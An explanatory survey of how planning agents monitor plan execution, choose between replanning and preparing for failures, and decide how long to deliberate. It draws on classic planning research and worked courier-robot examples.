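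With this method, the agent never continues with a plan that has stopped being optimal, as long as the model and the observed state are correct. But it may replan unnecessarily, because the total for an alternative is partly an optimistic estimate. An alternative that looks better than the current plan may turn out to be worse or may never reach the goal, and the agent could find out only by planning further.

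In their main test, Fritz and McIlraith solved nine shopping problems from a planning competition and then changed one fact at a time, for example by multiplying a price by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, which gave 2,574 cases. The check was on average 209 times as fast as planning from scratch, and it was slower in only eight cases. In a second domain, with two problems, it was about 140 times as fast.

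| Result of the check | Cases |
|---|---|
| Plan still optimal, agent continues | 1,785 |
| Plan no longer reaches the goal, agent replans | 105 |
| Plan may no longer be optimal, agent replans | 684 |

In 340 of the 684 doubtful cases, replanning showed that the old plan was still the best. An agent that uses the check still has to replan in 789 cases, or about 31 percent. If replanning took equally long in every case and checking took no time, the agent would finish about three times as fast overall, not 209 times. The share of harmless changes also depends on how the researchers chose the changes. In a real building, one event may alter many facts at once.

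### Repairing the plan or starting again

An agent whose plan has failed can repair it or discard it and make a new one from the current state. Planex does a simple form of repair when it tries to get back to one of its old conditions. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) describes a more thorough form. SIPE, a planner at SRI International, was designed to keep as much of the old plan as was reasonable.

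SIPE could do this because it stored the reasons for each part of a plan. It recorded which later step required each condition, and therefore how long the condition had to stay true. It also planned in levels, which linked detailed steps to the larger goals they served. When a user reported an unexpected event, SIPE added an action called "Mother Nature" to the plan, with the event as its effect, and worked out the consequences for the remaining steps.

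It then looked for six kinds of problem:

- The last action did not achieve its purpose.
- A condition that the plan had to preserve is no longer true.
- An action depends on something unknown, such as the location of an object.
- A condition that the planner expected to find true later, without any work, will be false.
- The assumption behind a chosen method has failed.
- The results of parallel branches no longer hold together.

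If a condition has become false, SIPE can usually make it a goal again and let the planner find the missing steps. If the assumption behind a method has failed, SIPE removes all of that method's steps and looks for another way to reach the larger goal.

In one of Wilkins's examples, SIPE has to put block A on block C and any blue block on any red block. It plans to use R2, a red block. After A is in place, the user reports that block D has appeared on R2. SIPE first looks for another object with the right properties, finds that the red block R1 is free, and changes the plan only by replacing R2 with R1. In a second version of the problem, R1 isn't allowed. SIPE then makes "R2 is clear" a goal, and the planner adds a step that moves D to the table.

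These are easy repairs. Wilkins says that SIPE couldn't handle drastic changes, which leave little of the old plan usable, and he didn't expect a general repair program to do very well without knowledge of the typical errors in its domain. SIPE also relied on a user to type in what had happened, and it treated those reports as correct. A robot with a camera would first have to work out from the picture that there is a block on R2.

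Repairing a plan is not guaranteed to be easier than making a new one. Fritz and McIlraith cite a 1995 proof by Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler that reusing an old plan is, in the worst case, as hard as planning from scratch, even if the old and new problems are very similar. The old plan may differ from every solution to the new problem, and the agent may then have wasted time trying to repair it.

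In practice, repair often does better than its worst case. Maria Fox and colleagues showed in 2006 that it could produce new plans faster than replanning from scratch, and with fewer changes. They called the similarity between the old and new plans stability. Stability is useful when others rely on the plan. If a colleague is waiting for the courier at a particular desk, a new plan that saves one minute but ends at a different desk may not be an improvement. However, being able to repair a plan doesn't settle whether the agent should have prepared for the failure in advance.

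### How often to look

Checks take time, so an agent may do better to carry out several steps between them. Suppose each step takes one minute, a check takes c minutes, and each step has a small probability λ of ruining the plan in a way that only a check would reveal. If the agent checks after every n steps, it spends c/n minutes per step on checking. When the plan fails, the agent wastes about n/2 minutes on average before it notices. The total loss per step is roughly

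c/n + λ·n/2

which is smallest when n = √(2c/λ). If a check takes half a minute and one step in a hundred ruins the plan, the agent should check every ten steps and will lose about 0.1 minutes per step. If it checks after every step, it loses about 0.5 minutes. If failures become four times as common, the best interval is half as long.

The formula applies only when a failed plan wastes nothing but time. If the next step is irreversible, the agent should check before taking it, even if it checked recently. Some facts also matter only at certain points. The courier needs the door to be open until it has gone through, so the most useful moment to look is just before step 2, and looking afterwards doesn't help. Fritz and McIlraith note that stored conditions are useful here too, since an agent with limited sensing can check the facts in them and ignore the rest.

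When an agent observes something unexpected, it has to decide whether to check for other problems. Wilkins calls this a large trade-off, because interpreting a picture of an unexpected scene can take a lot of computation. SIPE was built on the assumption that as little as possible had gone wrong. If it received a report that block A was not on block B, it didn't check whether B was still in the right place.

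### When to reconsider

Even an agent that observes everything effortlessly needs time to work out how changes affect its plans. Researchers studied this problem around 1990 in the Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent carries tiles to holes while objects appear and disappear. Pollack and Ringuette designed it so that experimenters could adjust both the agent and its surroundings (*Introducing the Tileworld*, 1990). The results are now mainly of historical interest, but the experiments separated how fast the world changes from how readily the agent reconsiders, which is hard to do with a real robot.

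In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time reviewing plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents did better because they noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared or a better one had opened.

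Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the comparison in a richer version of the Tileworld, where agents also needed fuel and earned more for matching the shapes of tiles and holes. The experiment covered 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change, with 51 runs for each combination. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered its plan before finishing it, while the least committed stopped to weigh every change it noticed.

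The committed agent scored higher on average at every rate of change. Its advantage was small in slow worlds, grew as the world changed faster, and then shrank. At the slowest and fastest rates, the difference was not statistically significant. Pollack attributes the growth to more distractions and less time to deal with them. The advantage later shrank because an agent in a very fast world completes only a few of the tasks on offer, so missing a good opportunity matters more.

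Pollack's results support commitment more strongly than Kinny and Georgeff's, in which cautious agents outperformed more committed ones when the world changed quickly. The two experiments defined commitment somewhat differently, which may partly explain the disagreement. In Pollack's strategy, filtering, the agent ignores new options that conflict with its current plan unless they look important enough to trigger an override. An agent with a good override can stay committed most of the time and still react to the few changes that matter.

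Neither experiment shows how often today's robots or language-model agents should reconsider their plans. The best level of commitment depends on how long deliberation takes compared with how quickly the world changes, and the experimenters chose both. In the same environment, an agent that can reconsider in a hundredth of a second has much less reason to be bold than one that needs a minute.

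## Is it better to prepare for failures or to replan when they happen?

An agent that monitors its plan can deal with failures as they occur, so it doesn't have to prepare for many that never happen. But replanning helps only if the agent can still reach the goal after the failure. An agent that relies on replanning may also take a different first step from one that prepares, such as leaving at once instead of making a phone call.

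### Assuming, hedging and anticipating

Agents can treat uncertainty in three ways when they plan.

- An agent that *assumes* plans as if the likeliest outcome were certain. If it observes something else, it makes a new plan from there.
- An agent that *hedges* weighs every outcome by its probability, but it looks for the best fixed sequence of actions, as if it would never observe anything again. It then observes anyway and makes a new fixed sequence.
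- An agent that *anticipates* takes into account that it will observe more later and can choose differently depending on what it sees.

Only an agent that anticipates failures has a reason to act just to learn a fact. Suppose the courier robot can phone the caretaker before it leaves to find out whether the door is open. The call takes one minute, and the door is open with probability 0.7. As before, the short way takes 4 minutes, the long way takes 10, and a robot that finds the door locked and walks back needs 14 in total. A failed delivery counts as 24 minutes.

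A robot that calls first takes 1 + 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.8 minutes on average. Going to the door to look takes an average of 7.0 minutes, so the call saves only 0.2 minutes. If a one-way gate stops the robot from walking back, either route takes an average of 10 minutes without the call, and the call saves 3.2 minutes.

An assuming robot never calls, with or without the gate. It plans as if the door were open, so it calculates that the short way would take 4 minutes if it left at once and 5 if it called first. A hedging robot doesn't call either. It accounts for the chance that the door is locked, but it compares fixed sequences of actions, and a call makes each of them a minute longer.

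Assuming and hedging can still lead to different routes. The table shows the average times if the door is open with probability 0.6.

| What the robot does | Can walk back | Cannot walk back |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes the door is open, replans if it is locked | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Hedges, and so takes the long way | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Anticipates, and so calls first | 7.4 | 7.4 |

The hedging robot calculates that the short way would take 12 minutes on average if it never turned back, so it goes the long way. This is the safer choice if there is a gate. Without a gate, the hedging robot ignores its ability to respond to a locked door and takes two minutes longer than the robot that assumed the door was open. Accounting for uncertainty can therefore make an agent's choice worse if the agent doesn't also account for later observations.

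If the robot can walk back, it should call only when the probability that the door is open is between about 0.17 and 0.75. With the gate, the upper limit rises to about 0.93. Outside the range, the robot should go without calling, taking the long way if the probability is lower and the short way if it is higher. Working this out is easy for one door, but an anticipating planner may have to consider a new set of branches for every observation.

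### The planner that won by assuming

An assuming planner won the first international probabilistic planning competition, in 2004. Most of its rivals used Markov decision processes, in which each action can lead to several states with known probabilities, and tried to account for all those outcomes. The winner used the probabilities only to identify the most likely outcomes.

FF-Replan (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) replaced every uncertain action with a version that always had its most likely outcome. It gave the resulting problem to FF, a fast classical planner, and carried out FF's plan until it reached an unexpected state. Then it called FF again from that state.

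During the competition, a server simulated the world. It sent each planner the current state, received an action, and sent back the next state. Planners had 15 minutes to attempt each problem up to 30 times.

Of the 20 problems, 14 involved stacking blocks with an unreliable gripper or delivering boxes with vehicles that sometimes went to the wrong city. Mistakes in these problems took time to correct but did no lasting damage. FF-Replan attempted each problem 30 times and succeeded every time on 12 of the 14. It failed on two of the larger block problems, apparently because FF took too long to find a plan.

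The results for the other six problems were much more mixed. The table gives the number of successful attempts out of 30. It includes a later version of FF-Replan that Yoon and colleagues tested after the competition.

| Problem | FF-Replan in 2004 | Later version | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks that may explode | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Sorting files into folders | 14 | 29 | 30 |
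| Driving, with spare tires on one route only | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Driving, with roadside help for flat tires | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi with risky double moves | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Travel with actions that rarely succeed | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The later version turns each possible outcome into a separate action, so the planner can choose whichever outcome it needs. This solved the travel problem, where an action usually has no effect and the agent has to repeat it until it works. A planner that assumes the likeliest outcome concludes that arriving is impossible. The later version assumes that the next attempt will succeed, and tries again if it doesn't.

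Neither version did well when a flat tire could end the trip and only one of the two routes had spare tires along the way. A planner that assumes there will be no flat tires has no reason to prefer the route with spares, so it may already be stranded by the time it replans.

Yoon and colleagues also ran the later version of FF-Replan on the problems from the 2006 competition, which it had not entered. FF-Replan had a higher success rate than the official winner in eight of nine domains. But they acknowledge that most of the competition problems did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty. Many of the 2006 tire problems could be solved without choosing a route carefully, and in others FF-Replan seems to have been lucky.

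FF-Replan's speed was a large part of its advantage. FF could solve problems too big for planners that considered every outcome. The competition therefore showed that, under a time limit, a fast planner with a crude model can beat a slow one with a better model. It provided less evidence about how much an agent gains from preparing for failures when it has time to.

### Problems that punish replanning

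Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, asked which problems would put a planner like FF-Replan at a disadvantage. A blog post by treszkai (2018), *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, summarizes their answer. They call a problem *probabilistically interesting* if a planner loses important information when it replaces the uncertain actions with predictable ones. Such a problem has three features:

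- There is more than one way to reach the goal.
- The agent's choices, and not just luck, affect which way it goes.
- There is a dead end, meaning a state from which the agent can't reach the goal, and the agent can make it less likely by choosing a different action. Both the riskier and the safer action must leave some chance of success.

The last condition rules out problems in which one action leads only to disaster, since even a crude planner would avoid that action. It also rules out the ordinary block-stacking problems from 2004, because the gripper can pick up a dropped block again. By this standard, most of the competition tested how quickly planners could recover from setbacks rather than how well they avoided irreversible failures.

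Little and Thiébaux's simplest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. People below will certainly put it back if the person calls for help. The person can also climb down without it, but with a 40 percent chance of a fatal fall. A planner that considers only the most likely outcome assumes the climb will succeed, and climbing takes fewer steps than calling for help and using the ladder. It therefore chooses the climb, even though replanning can't help after a fatal fall.

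A classical planner can use some information about the probabilities if it treats each outcome as a separate action, gives it a weight of −log(probability), and looks for the sequence with the lowest total weight. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so this sequence is the one most likely to happen exactly as planned. For the person on the roof, the safe sequence has probability 1 and the climb has probability 0.6, so the planner correctly chooses the safe sequence.

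This method also fails on some problems because it compares single sequences of events. Suppose the people below will bring either a ladder or a rope, with equal probability, and both are completely safe. Calling for help still always works, but the ladder sequence and the rope sequence each have probability 0.5. The planner compares each with 0.6 for the climb and again tells the person to climb, when it should have added the probabilities of the two safe sequences.

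Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, note that unavoidable dead ends are common when actions can fail or resources are limited. A planner can't remove the risk in these cases, but it can look for the policy most likely to reach the goal. Even that policy won't prepare for every failure, because preparing for one may use up fuel or time that the agent needs for another.

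### Which failures deserve preparation

An agent can prepare for a failure by working out its response in advance, or by acting differently beforehand so that a response will be possible. A driver can usually wait until a tire goes flat to think about how to change it, but has to choose the route with spare tires before setting out. Replanning can't replace this second kind of preparation.

Preparing for a failure is worthwhile if the probability of the failure, multiplied by the time that preparation would save if it happened, is greater than the time preparation takes. Suppose a route where spare tires are available takes 5 minutes longer, and a flat tire without a spare would strand the driver for 240 minutes. If the probability of a flat is 0.05, the longer route avoids an average of 12 minutes stranded, so it is worth taking. If the probability is 0.02, it avoids an average of 4.8 minutes,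 slightly less than the 5 minutes it adds.

Working out a response in advance also helps when the agent won't have time to think. The tutorial *Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, by Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux, uses the example of K9, a rover that drives, digs and places instruments within limits on time and energy. Its wheels may slip, or it may lose track of the object it is approaching. The tutorial lists processing power, safety, lost opportunities and dead ends as problems for replanning. But it also describes plans with large safety margins as wasteful and conditional plans as very hard to make.

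An agent can combine the two approaches. *Incremental contingency planning for recovering from critical outcomes in high-probability seed plans* (E-Martín, R-Moreno and Smith, 2017) describes a method that starts with a plan that is likely to succeed and adds branches for critical failures. The agent can then leave minor failures to replanning. In the tire problem, a planner would need to consider the lack of spares before the trip but could ignore a wrong turn that takes two minutes to correct.

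### Planning in sampled futures

Hindsight optimization is another compromise, in which the agent plans for many possible futures instead of only the likeliest one. Kiesel and Ruml (2014), in *Planning Under Temporal Uncertainty Using Hindsight Optimization*, describe the steps:

1. Draw a number of possible futures at random. In each one, every unknown fact and every uncertain outcome has a definite value.
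2. For each action the agent could take now, and for each future, find the best way to continue after that action. A planner for predictable worlds can do this, because nothing in the future is uncertain any more.
3. Average the results for each action over all the futures, and carry out the action with the best average.
4. Observe what happens, update the probabilities, and start again.

This method handles the person on the roof correctly. Climbing succeeds in about 60 percent of the sampled futures. Calling for help succeeds in all of them, because the helpers bring either a ladder or a rope in each future and both count as successes.

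The weakness is in the second step. The planner finds the best continuation for each future separately, as if the agent would know after its first action which future it was in. Written as a formula, the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + E[ max R_later ]

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and R_later is the total reward for the actions that follow. The maximum is over sequences of later actions. It should come outside the expectation if the agent has to fix those actions without learning anything more. With the maximum inside, the agent gets credit for information that it may never receive.

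In the courier example, where the door is open with probability 0.7, hindsight optimization correctly estimates that calling the caretaker takes 6.8 minutes on average. It gives the same estimate for standing still for a minute, because in each sampled future the planner then chooses the right route. Standing still for six seconds gets an estimate of 5.9 minutes, which looks better than calling. Going to the door, if it counts as a single action, gets 7.0. The robot therefore waits for six seconds, learns nothing, and repeats the calculation with the same result. It could stand there forever, because each calculation assumes it will know whether the door is open after the next pause.

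Kiesel and Ruml acknowledge that the technique is "unsound", but it worked well in many of their tests. In one, a simulated office robot had to find an object that could be in any of up to five places and deliver it. The robot succeeded every time, and needed fewer actions when it sampled five or ten futures than when it sampled one. It had to visit the possible locations anyway to pick up the object, so it got the information it needed without planning to gather it. In a harder test, the robot also had to hand something to a visitor who would arrive at an uncertain time and soon leave. With ten samples, it met both goals in all but the most difficult setting.

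McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, tested hindsight optimization with hidden opponents. On a 7 × 7 grid, a navy ship had to protect four cargo ships against one to three submarines, which it could detect only from an adjacent square. In 200 random worlds, hindsight optimization had lower average costs than fixed patrols or patrols that responded to attacks. It led the ship to patrol without being programmed to. A version that never updated its beliefs about the submarines also beat the patrols, so much of the benefit came from considering several possible futures. A planner that could see all the submarines did better still, which gives a rough idea of how much the missing information mattered.

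Other sampling methods avoid the blind spot, including UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search that is certain to find the best action if it can draw unlimited samples. Kiesel and Ruml cite a 2010 comparison by Eyerich, Keller and Helmert on the Canadian Traveler's Problem, in which a driver learns that a road is blocked only on reaching it. UCT did better with many samples, but hindsight optimization performed well with a moderate number. An agent with little time to plan may therefore accept hindsight optimization's blind spot, especially if it will learn most of what it needs while acting.

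### When an agent has to experiment

Control theorists distinguish *passive learning*, in which an agent learns from whatever it happens to observe, from *active learning*, in which it chooses actions partly for what they will reveal. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, measured the difference in a problem with only two periods. The agent starts at position x₀ = 0, and its position changes according to

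xₖ₊₁ = a·xₖ + b·uₖ + c + vₖ

Here uₖ is the agent's push, c is a constant drift, and vₖ is a random disturbance. The agent sees its position exactly but doesn't know b, the effect of a push. Its penalty grows with the squares of its positions and pushes.

Suppose a boat is drifting away from a dock, and its motor may be wired backwards. The pilot can learn which way the motor pushes by running it and watching how the boat moves, but learns nothing about the motor by leaving it off and letting the boat drift.

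Bar-Shalom and Tse compared several methods in seven cases with different numbers. They ran 10,000 simulations for each estimate of a method's average cost, and searched over many such estimates to find the best first push. The table shows three of the methods. The assuming agent treats its average estimate of b as certain. For a normal distribution, this average is also the most likely value. The anticipating agent uses an approximation, so it doesn't always find the optimum.

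| Case | Assumes | Hedges | Anticipates | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 18.158 | 17.239 | 17.350 | 17.230 |
| II | 17.178 | 12.533 | 12.652 | 12.497 |
| III | 18.474 | 14.554 | 15.070 | 14.538 |
| IV | 24.10 | 24.10 | 18.70 | 17.60 |
| V | 2.114 | 1.889 | 1.933 | 1.881 |
| VI | 1.563 | 1.414 | 1.422 | 1.411 |
| VII | 0.656 | 0.633 | 0.681 | 0.605 |

Case IV differs from case II only in the agent's initial estimate of b, which is 0 instead of −0.5. With an estimate of −0.5, the agent has some idea which way the motor pushes, but with an estimate of 0, a push is as likely to make things worse as better. The assuming and hedging agents therefore don't push in the first period, and because they learn nothing about b, they don't push in the second either. MacRae's and Chow's more elaborate methods, which Bar-Shalom and Tse also tested, fail in the same way.

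The anticipating agent makes a first push of 2.40, which is larger than the optimal 1.67 but still lowers the cost from 24.10 to 18.70. The optimal push reduces the variance of the agent's estimate of b from 0.5 to about 0.06. It adds about 1.0 to the cost of the first period and saves about 7.5 in the second, when the agent knows which way to push.

The rule for the last push shows why the methods behave as they do. Let m be where the boat would end up on average without a push, r the weight on the squared push, b̂ the agent's current estimate of b, and σ² its variance. The best last push is

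u = −b̂·m / (r + b̂² + σ²)

The assuming agent leaves out σ², so with b̂ = −0.5, σ² = 0.5 and r = 0.2, as at the start of case II, it would push more than twice as hard as it should. When the motor's effect is uncertain, a strong push makes the boat's position more uncertain, so the agent should be cautious. This is why hedging beats assuming in six of the seven cases. But if b̂ is 0, the formula gives a push of 0, no matter how far the boat is drifting. That is wrong in the first period, though it is right in the last, when the agent has no later period in which to use what it learns.

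In the other six cases, the hedging agent did better than the anticipating one. It came within 0.5 percent of the optimum in five of them and did 4.6 percent worse than the optimum in case VII. It already had a reason to push, and its pushes revealed b by accident. The approximation made the anticipating agent too cautious, so its first pushes were smaller than optimal.

Bar-Shalom and Tse suggest that hedging did so well partly because the problem had only two periods. Over a longer run, an agent can use what it learns many more times, so early experiments should be worth more. The results in the table support the fairly narrow conclusion that an agent needs to plan experiments when its ordinary actions wouldn't teach it what it needs to know, and that otherwise replanning may be good enough.

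### When replanning is almost optimal

Mohamed, Chakravorty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Feedback Law in Stochastic Optimal Nonlinear Control*, reach a much more favorable conclusion about replanning. Their agent finds the best sequence of actions assuming no random disturbances, carries out the first action, observes the new state, and plans again for the remaining time. They prove that its expected cost is within order ε⁴ of the optimum, where ε scales the disturbances.

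In their model, the state changes in small steps of length Δt:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (f(xₜ) + g(xₜ)·uₜ)·Δt + ε·wₜ·√Δt

The functions f and g describe the predictable part of the motion, and wₜ is the random part. The proof writes the expected cost as a series:

J = J₀ + ε²·J₁ + ε⁴·J₂ + …

J₀ is the cost without disturbances, and J₁ is the main effect of adding them. Mohamed and colleagues show that both terms are the same for the replanning agent as for the optimal policy. The two costs can differ only from the ε⁴ term onward.

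Ignoring small disturbances when planning loses little because performance is nearly flat around an optimum. The disturbances change the best action by an amount of order ε², and a small error in the action worsens performance by only about the square of that error, so the loss is of order ε⁴. If ε is already small, halving it divides the main performance loss caused by the disturbances by 4, but divides the extra loss from ignoring them in planning by about 16. The theorem doesn't determine how small ε has to be before this extra loss is negligible in a particular problem.

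Mohamed and colleagues also compared replanning with numerical solutions of the full problem, including its uncertainty. In a one-dimensional example, the full solutions were no better than replanning in practice, and some were unreliable. Calculating the optimal policy is sensitive to small errors, so an agent may lose more through numerical errors than it gains by accounting for disturbances.

This doesn't contradict case IV, which makes different assumptions. Mohamed and colleagues assume that the agent knows f and g and sees the whole state at every step. It doesn't know future disturbances, but no experiment could reveal them. Bar-Shalom and Tse's agent sees its position but not b, and how it pushes determines how much it learns about b. This effect of actions on learning is called the dual effect, and it also leads to failures of certainty equivalence.

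Removing the disturbances wouldn't help the replanning agents in case IV. They still wouldn't push, and their cost would be about 23.8. An agent that gave even a tiny test push could work out b exactly from the boat's movement and bring its cost down to about 15.2. The gap between the two costs would grow from 6.5 to 8.6, because experiments are more informative when there is less noise.

The theorem also requires smooth motion, a penalty that is quadratic in the control, and no limits on how strongly the agent can act. The courier's door breaks these conditions because it is either open or locked, and the robot can't push harder to get through. The fall from the roof also breaks them, since no later action can correct it. Replanning is close to optimal when the agent can see where it is and small disturbances push it only slightly off course, as in many steering problems. Many problems with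 locks, cliffs or hidden facts don't fit this description.

### Deferring a decision or assuming a default

A planner that doesn't know whether the door is open can assume a default, such as that it is open, and plan the whole route. It can also defer the decision by planning to call and ask, then choosing the route once it has the answer.

An agent loses no time by deferring a choice if it learns the answer before its options diverge. Suppose both routes start with a one-minute drive down the same corridor, and the robot can phone to ask about the door on the way. It then knows which way to go when it reaches the junction, and its trip averages 5.8 minutes. But the plan still has to include the call. If the robot leaves the choice open and nobody tells it about the door, it will know no more at the junction than it did when it left.

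The steps before the decision also have to suit every option. If the long way goes outdoors and the parcel needs a rain cover, the robot has to fit the cover before it leaves or come back for it later. Fitting it first keeps both routes available but wastes time whenever the door is open.

A default lets the planner check the whole plan for conflicts and tell other people what to expect. Kiesel and Ruml note that their planner chooses only one action at a time, so it doesn't produce a complete plan to share with other agents. They suggest combining the plans from the sampled futures into one branching plan, and penalizing departures from it once others rely on it.

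The most likely assumption isn't always the best default, because some mistakes do more harm than others. With the one-way gate, the robot does better to assume that the door is locked, even when the probability that it's unlocked is 0.6. In the 2004 travel problem, the best default was to assume that an action would succeed even though it probably wouldn't, because a failed attempt did no lasting harm.

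An agent can also start on a default plan and check it before the first step it can't undo. Suppose the routes diverge at the start, and the one-way gate is a minute along the short way. The robot sets off for the door and calls the caretaker as it drives, so it gets the answer just before the gate. If the door is open, the trip takes 4 minutes. If it is locked, the robot drives back for a minute and takes the long way, for a total of 12. The average is 6.4 minutes, compared with 6.8 if the robot waits for the answer before leaving.

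## What if the world changes while the agent is thinking?

The courier that calls the caretaker while driving towards the door saves time because the call and the drive overlap. A robot that stands still to plan loses time when it could have been moving, and someone may lock the door while it compares routes.

### Planning as an action

Munson's 1971 paper on robot executives proposed treating a call to the planner as one more action, with its own expected benefits and drawbacks. The robot should therefore keep planning only while the expected improvement in the plan outweighs the delay and its expected consequences.

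Suppose the courier already has a route that takes 20 minutes, and each minute of planning shortens the expected trip by less than the previous minute did. In the last column, each minute of delay also carries a 10 percent risk that movers block a corridor, which would add 15 minutes to the trip.

| Minutes of planning | Expected trip | Planning and trip | The same, with movers about |
|---|---|---|---|
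| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 17 | 18.5 |
| 2 | 14 | 16 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 13 | 16 | 20.1 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 16.5 | 21.7 |

Without the movers, the robot should stop planning after two minutes, because a third minute of planning would save only as much time as it takes. It should stop after one minute if the movers are there. A second minute would still shorten the route by two minutes, but the delay and the added risk would together outweigh that saving.

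The rule can fail if the robot looks only one minute ahead. If the first minute of planning produced nothing and the second shortened the trip by five minutes, a robot that evaluated each minute separately would never start planning and would miss a net saving of three minutes. To avoid this, the robot has to predict how its planner will progress over a longer period, and that prediction takes time too.

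### Deciding how long to think

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) analyzes how hard it is to choose between acting and planning further in a Markov decision process. The agent has a planner that gradually improves a policy. At every step, the agent either takes the action its current policy recommends or lets the planner run a little longer. The world may change while the planner runs, as when gravity pulls on a hovering drone. The best choice depends on both the state of the world and the planner's progress, so the paper models the problem as a larger Markov decision process whose states include both.

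Solving the larger problem takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner to completion on the original one. Even so, exact reasoning is useless here, because the agent would spend more time deciding whether to plan than planning would take. To set up the larger problem, it might even have to run the planner to completion first, which would leave nothing to decide. It would also have to decide how long to spend on this decision, then how long to spend on deciding that, and so on without end.

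Lin therefore uses an approximation:

value of thinking = expected cost of acting now − expected cost of thinking for one more step and then acting

The agent keeps thinking as long as this value is positive. It calculates the value as if it will never think again after the next step, so the calculation is as short-sighted as the minute-by-minute rule, although the agent repeats it at every step. To estimate the benefit, Lin assumes that the planner's next improvement will be no larger than its last.

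In tests on a 100 × 100 grid with winds, when the agent stayed in place while thinking, this method did better than every fixed schedule Lin tried, such as thinking for a set number of steps at the start. In another version, the wind carried the agent along while it thought, usually away from the goal. Thinking for one to three steps and then acting was nearly optimal in that version, and the more careful calculation did worse on average. Sometimes the wind pushed the agent into an unfamiliar place, where it had to think again while the wind pushed it further. A crude time limit may therefore be better when delays do damage quickly.

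### Three ways to treat the clock

Much research on planning ignores the time that passes while the agent plans. *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (Coles, Karpas and colleagues, 2024) compares this approach with two more realistic settings.

| Setting | Does time pass during planning? | When can the first action start? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline planning | No | At time 0, with a complete plan |
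| Situated temporal planning | Yes | After the plan is complete |
| Concurrent planning and execution | Yes | Before the plan is complete |

Situated planning requires the planner to settle on every action by the time the first one starts. Concurrent planning only requires it to settle on each action by the time that action starts.

Suppose a robot has to serve dinner in 40 minutes. Planning the meal takes 15 minutes, boiling the water takes 15, and the rest of the cooking takes another 15. If the robot finishes planning before it starts cooking, dinner will be five minutes late. If it plans while the water heats, dinner will be ready ten minutes early. Coles and colleagues give a more urgent example, in which a truck is backing towards a self-driving car. The car should move out of the way first and work out the route to its destination afterwards.

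An agent that must finish planning before it acts still has to choose which plan to work on. If two partial plans each need five more minutes of planning and both expire in six, an agent that divides its time equally will finish neither. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (Sung, Shperberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a cook who needs a pot within 15 minutes. One pot is nearby but under a stack of dishes, and another is far away but uncovered. A robot in this position doesn't know how long each option will take to carry out or how long the necessary arm movements will take to compute.

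### A model of acting before the plan is complete

Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues (2023), in *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution*, represent the planner as n processes, each trying to complete one candidate plan. For each process i, the model specifies

- Hᵢ, the actions at the beginning of the plan, which the planner has already found,
- Mᵢ, the probability distribution of the computing time that the process still needs, and
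- Dᵢ, the probability distribution of the latest time at which the missing part of the plan can start.

In each unit of time, the agent gives computing time to one process. It can also start the next action from one of the Hᵢ if no other action is under way. Starting an action eliminates every process whose plan doesn't continue with that action. The agent succeeds if it completes a plan and still has time to carry it out, and the problem is to find the policy with the highest probability of success. The world is predictable in this model, and the agent is uncertain only about how long planning will take and about the unfinished parts of the plans.

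In their example, an agent has 30 minutes to reach terminal C at an airport.

| | Train | Taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Known part of the plan | Leaves in 6 minutes, takes 22 | Call takes 2 minutes, ride takes 20 |
| Missing part | Nothing (probability 0.8) or a 10-minute bus ride (0.2) | Payment takes 1 minute (0.5) or 10 minutes (0.5) |
| Planning time still needed | 8 minutes | 4 minutes (0.5) or 8 minutes (0.5) |

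If the agent has to complete its plan first, it can't take the train, which leaves before the eight minutes of planning are over. The taxi gets it there in time only if planning takes four minutes and payment takes one, so the probability of success is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

An agent that can act before its plan is complete works on the taxi plan for four minutes. If it finds a plan that will get it there in time, it takes the taxi. Otherwise it boards the train and finishes planning on board. Its probability of success is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85. Boarding the train without considering the taxi would give 0.8, so most of the gain comes from being able to leave with an incomplete plan.

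With a deadline of 25 minutes, the train would be too late, and the taxi would have to start within two minutes. No agent could complete the taxi plan by then, but an agent that called a taxi immediately would have a 0.5 probability of arriving in time.

Elboher and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard, even when all the deadlines are known, so there is probably no fast method that works for every case. If none of the plans has known first actions, the problem becomes one of dividing computing time among the candidates, which was already known to be NP-hard. Sung and colleagues prove that their robot problem is also NP-hard by showing that it is at least as hard as the knapsack problem with known item sizes. In their tests, a simple approximate method did almost as well as a much slower tree search.

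The problem is easier when deadlines are known and the known parts of the plans are short. An exact method can then solve it in time that grows only polynomially with the number of processes and time units. Elboher and colleagues prove that, whenever deadlines are known, some optimal policy starts each action as late as it safely can. Until then, the agent can keep planning without eliminating any candidates.

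One experiment tested approximate methods on a sliding-tile puzzle with a deadline of four times the estimated number of moves. When moves were quick, most methods usually succeeded. As moves took longer, the methods that had to complete a plan before the first move did worse, and those that could start moving before the plan was complete were less affected.

### When an early start is safe

An action taken before planning finishes eliminates only the candidate plans that don't include it at that point. If every route the courier robot is considering starts with loading the parcel, the robot can load it while the planner compares the routes. If two routes start with the lift and one starts with the stairs, getting into the lift eliminates the route that starts with the stairs.

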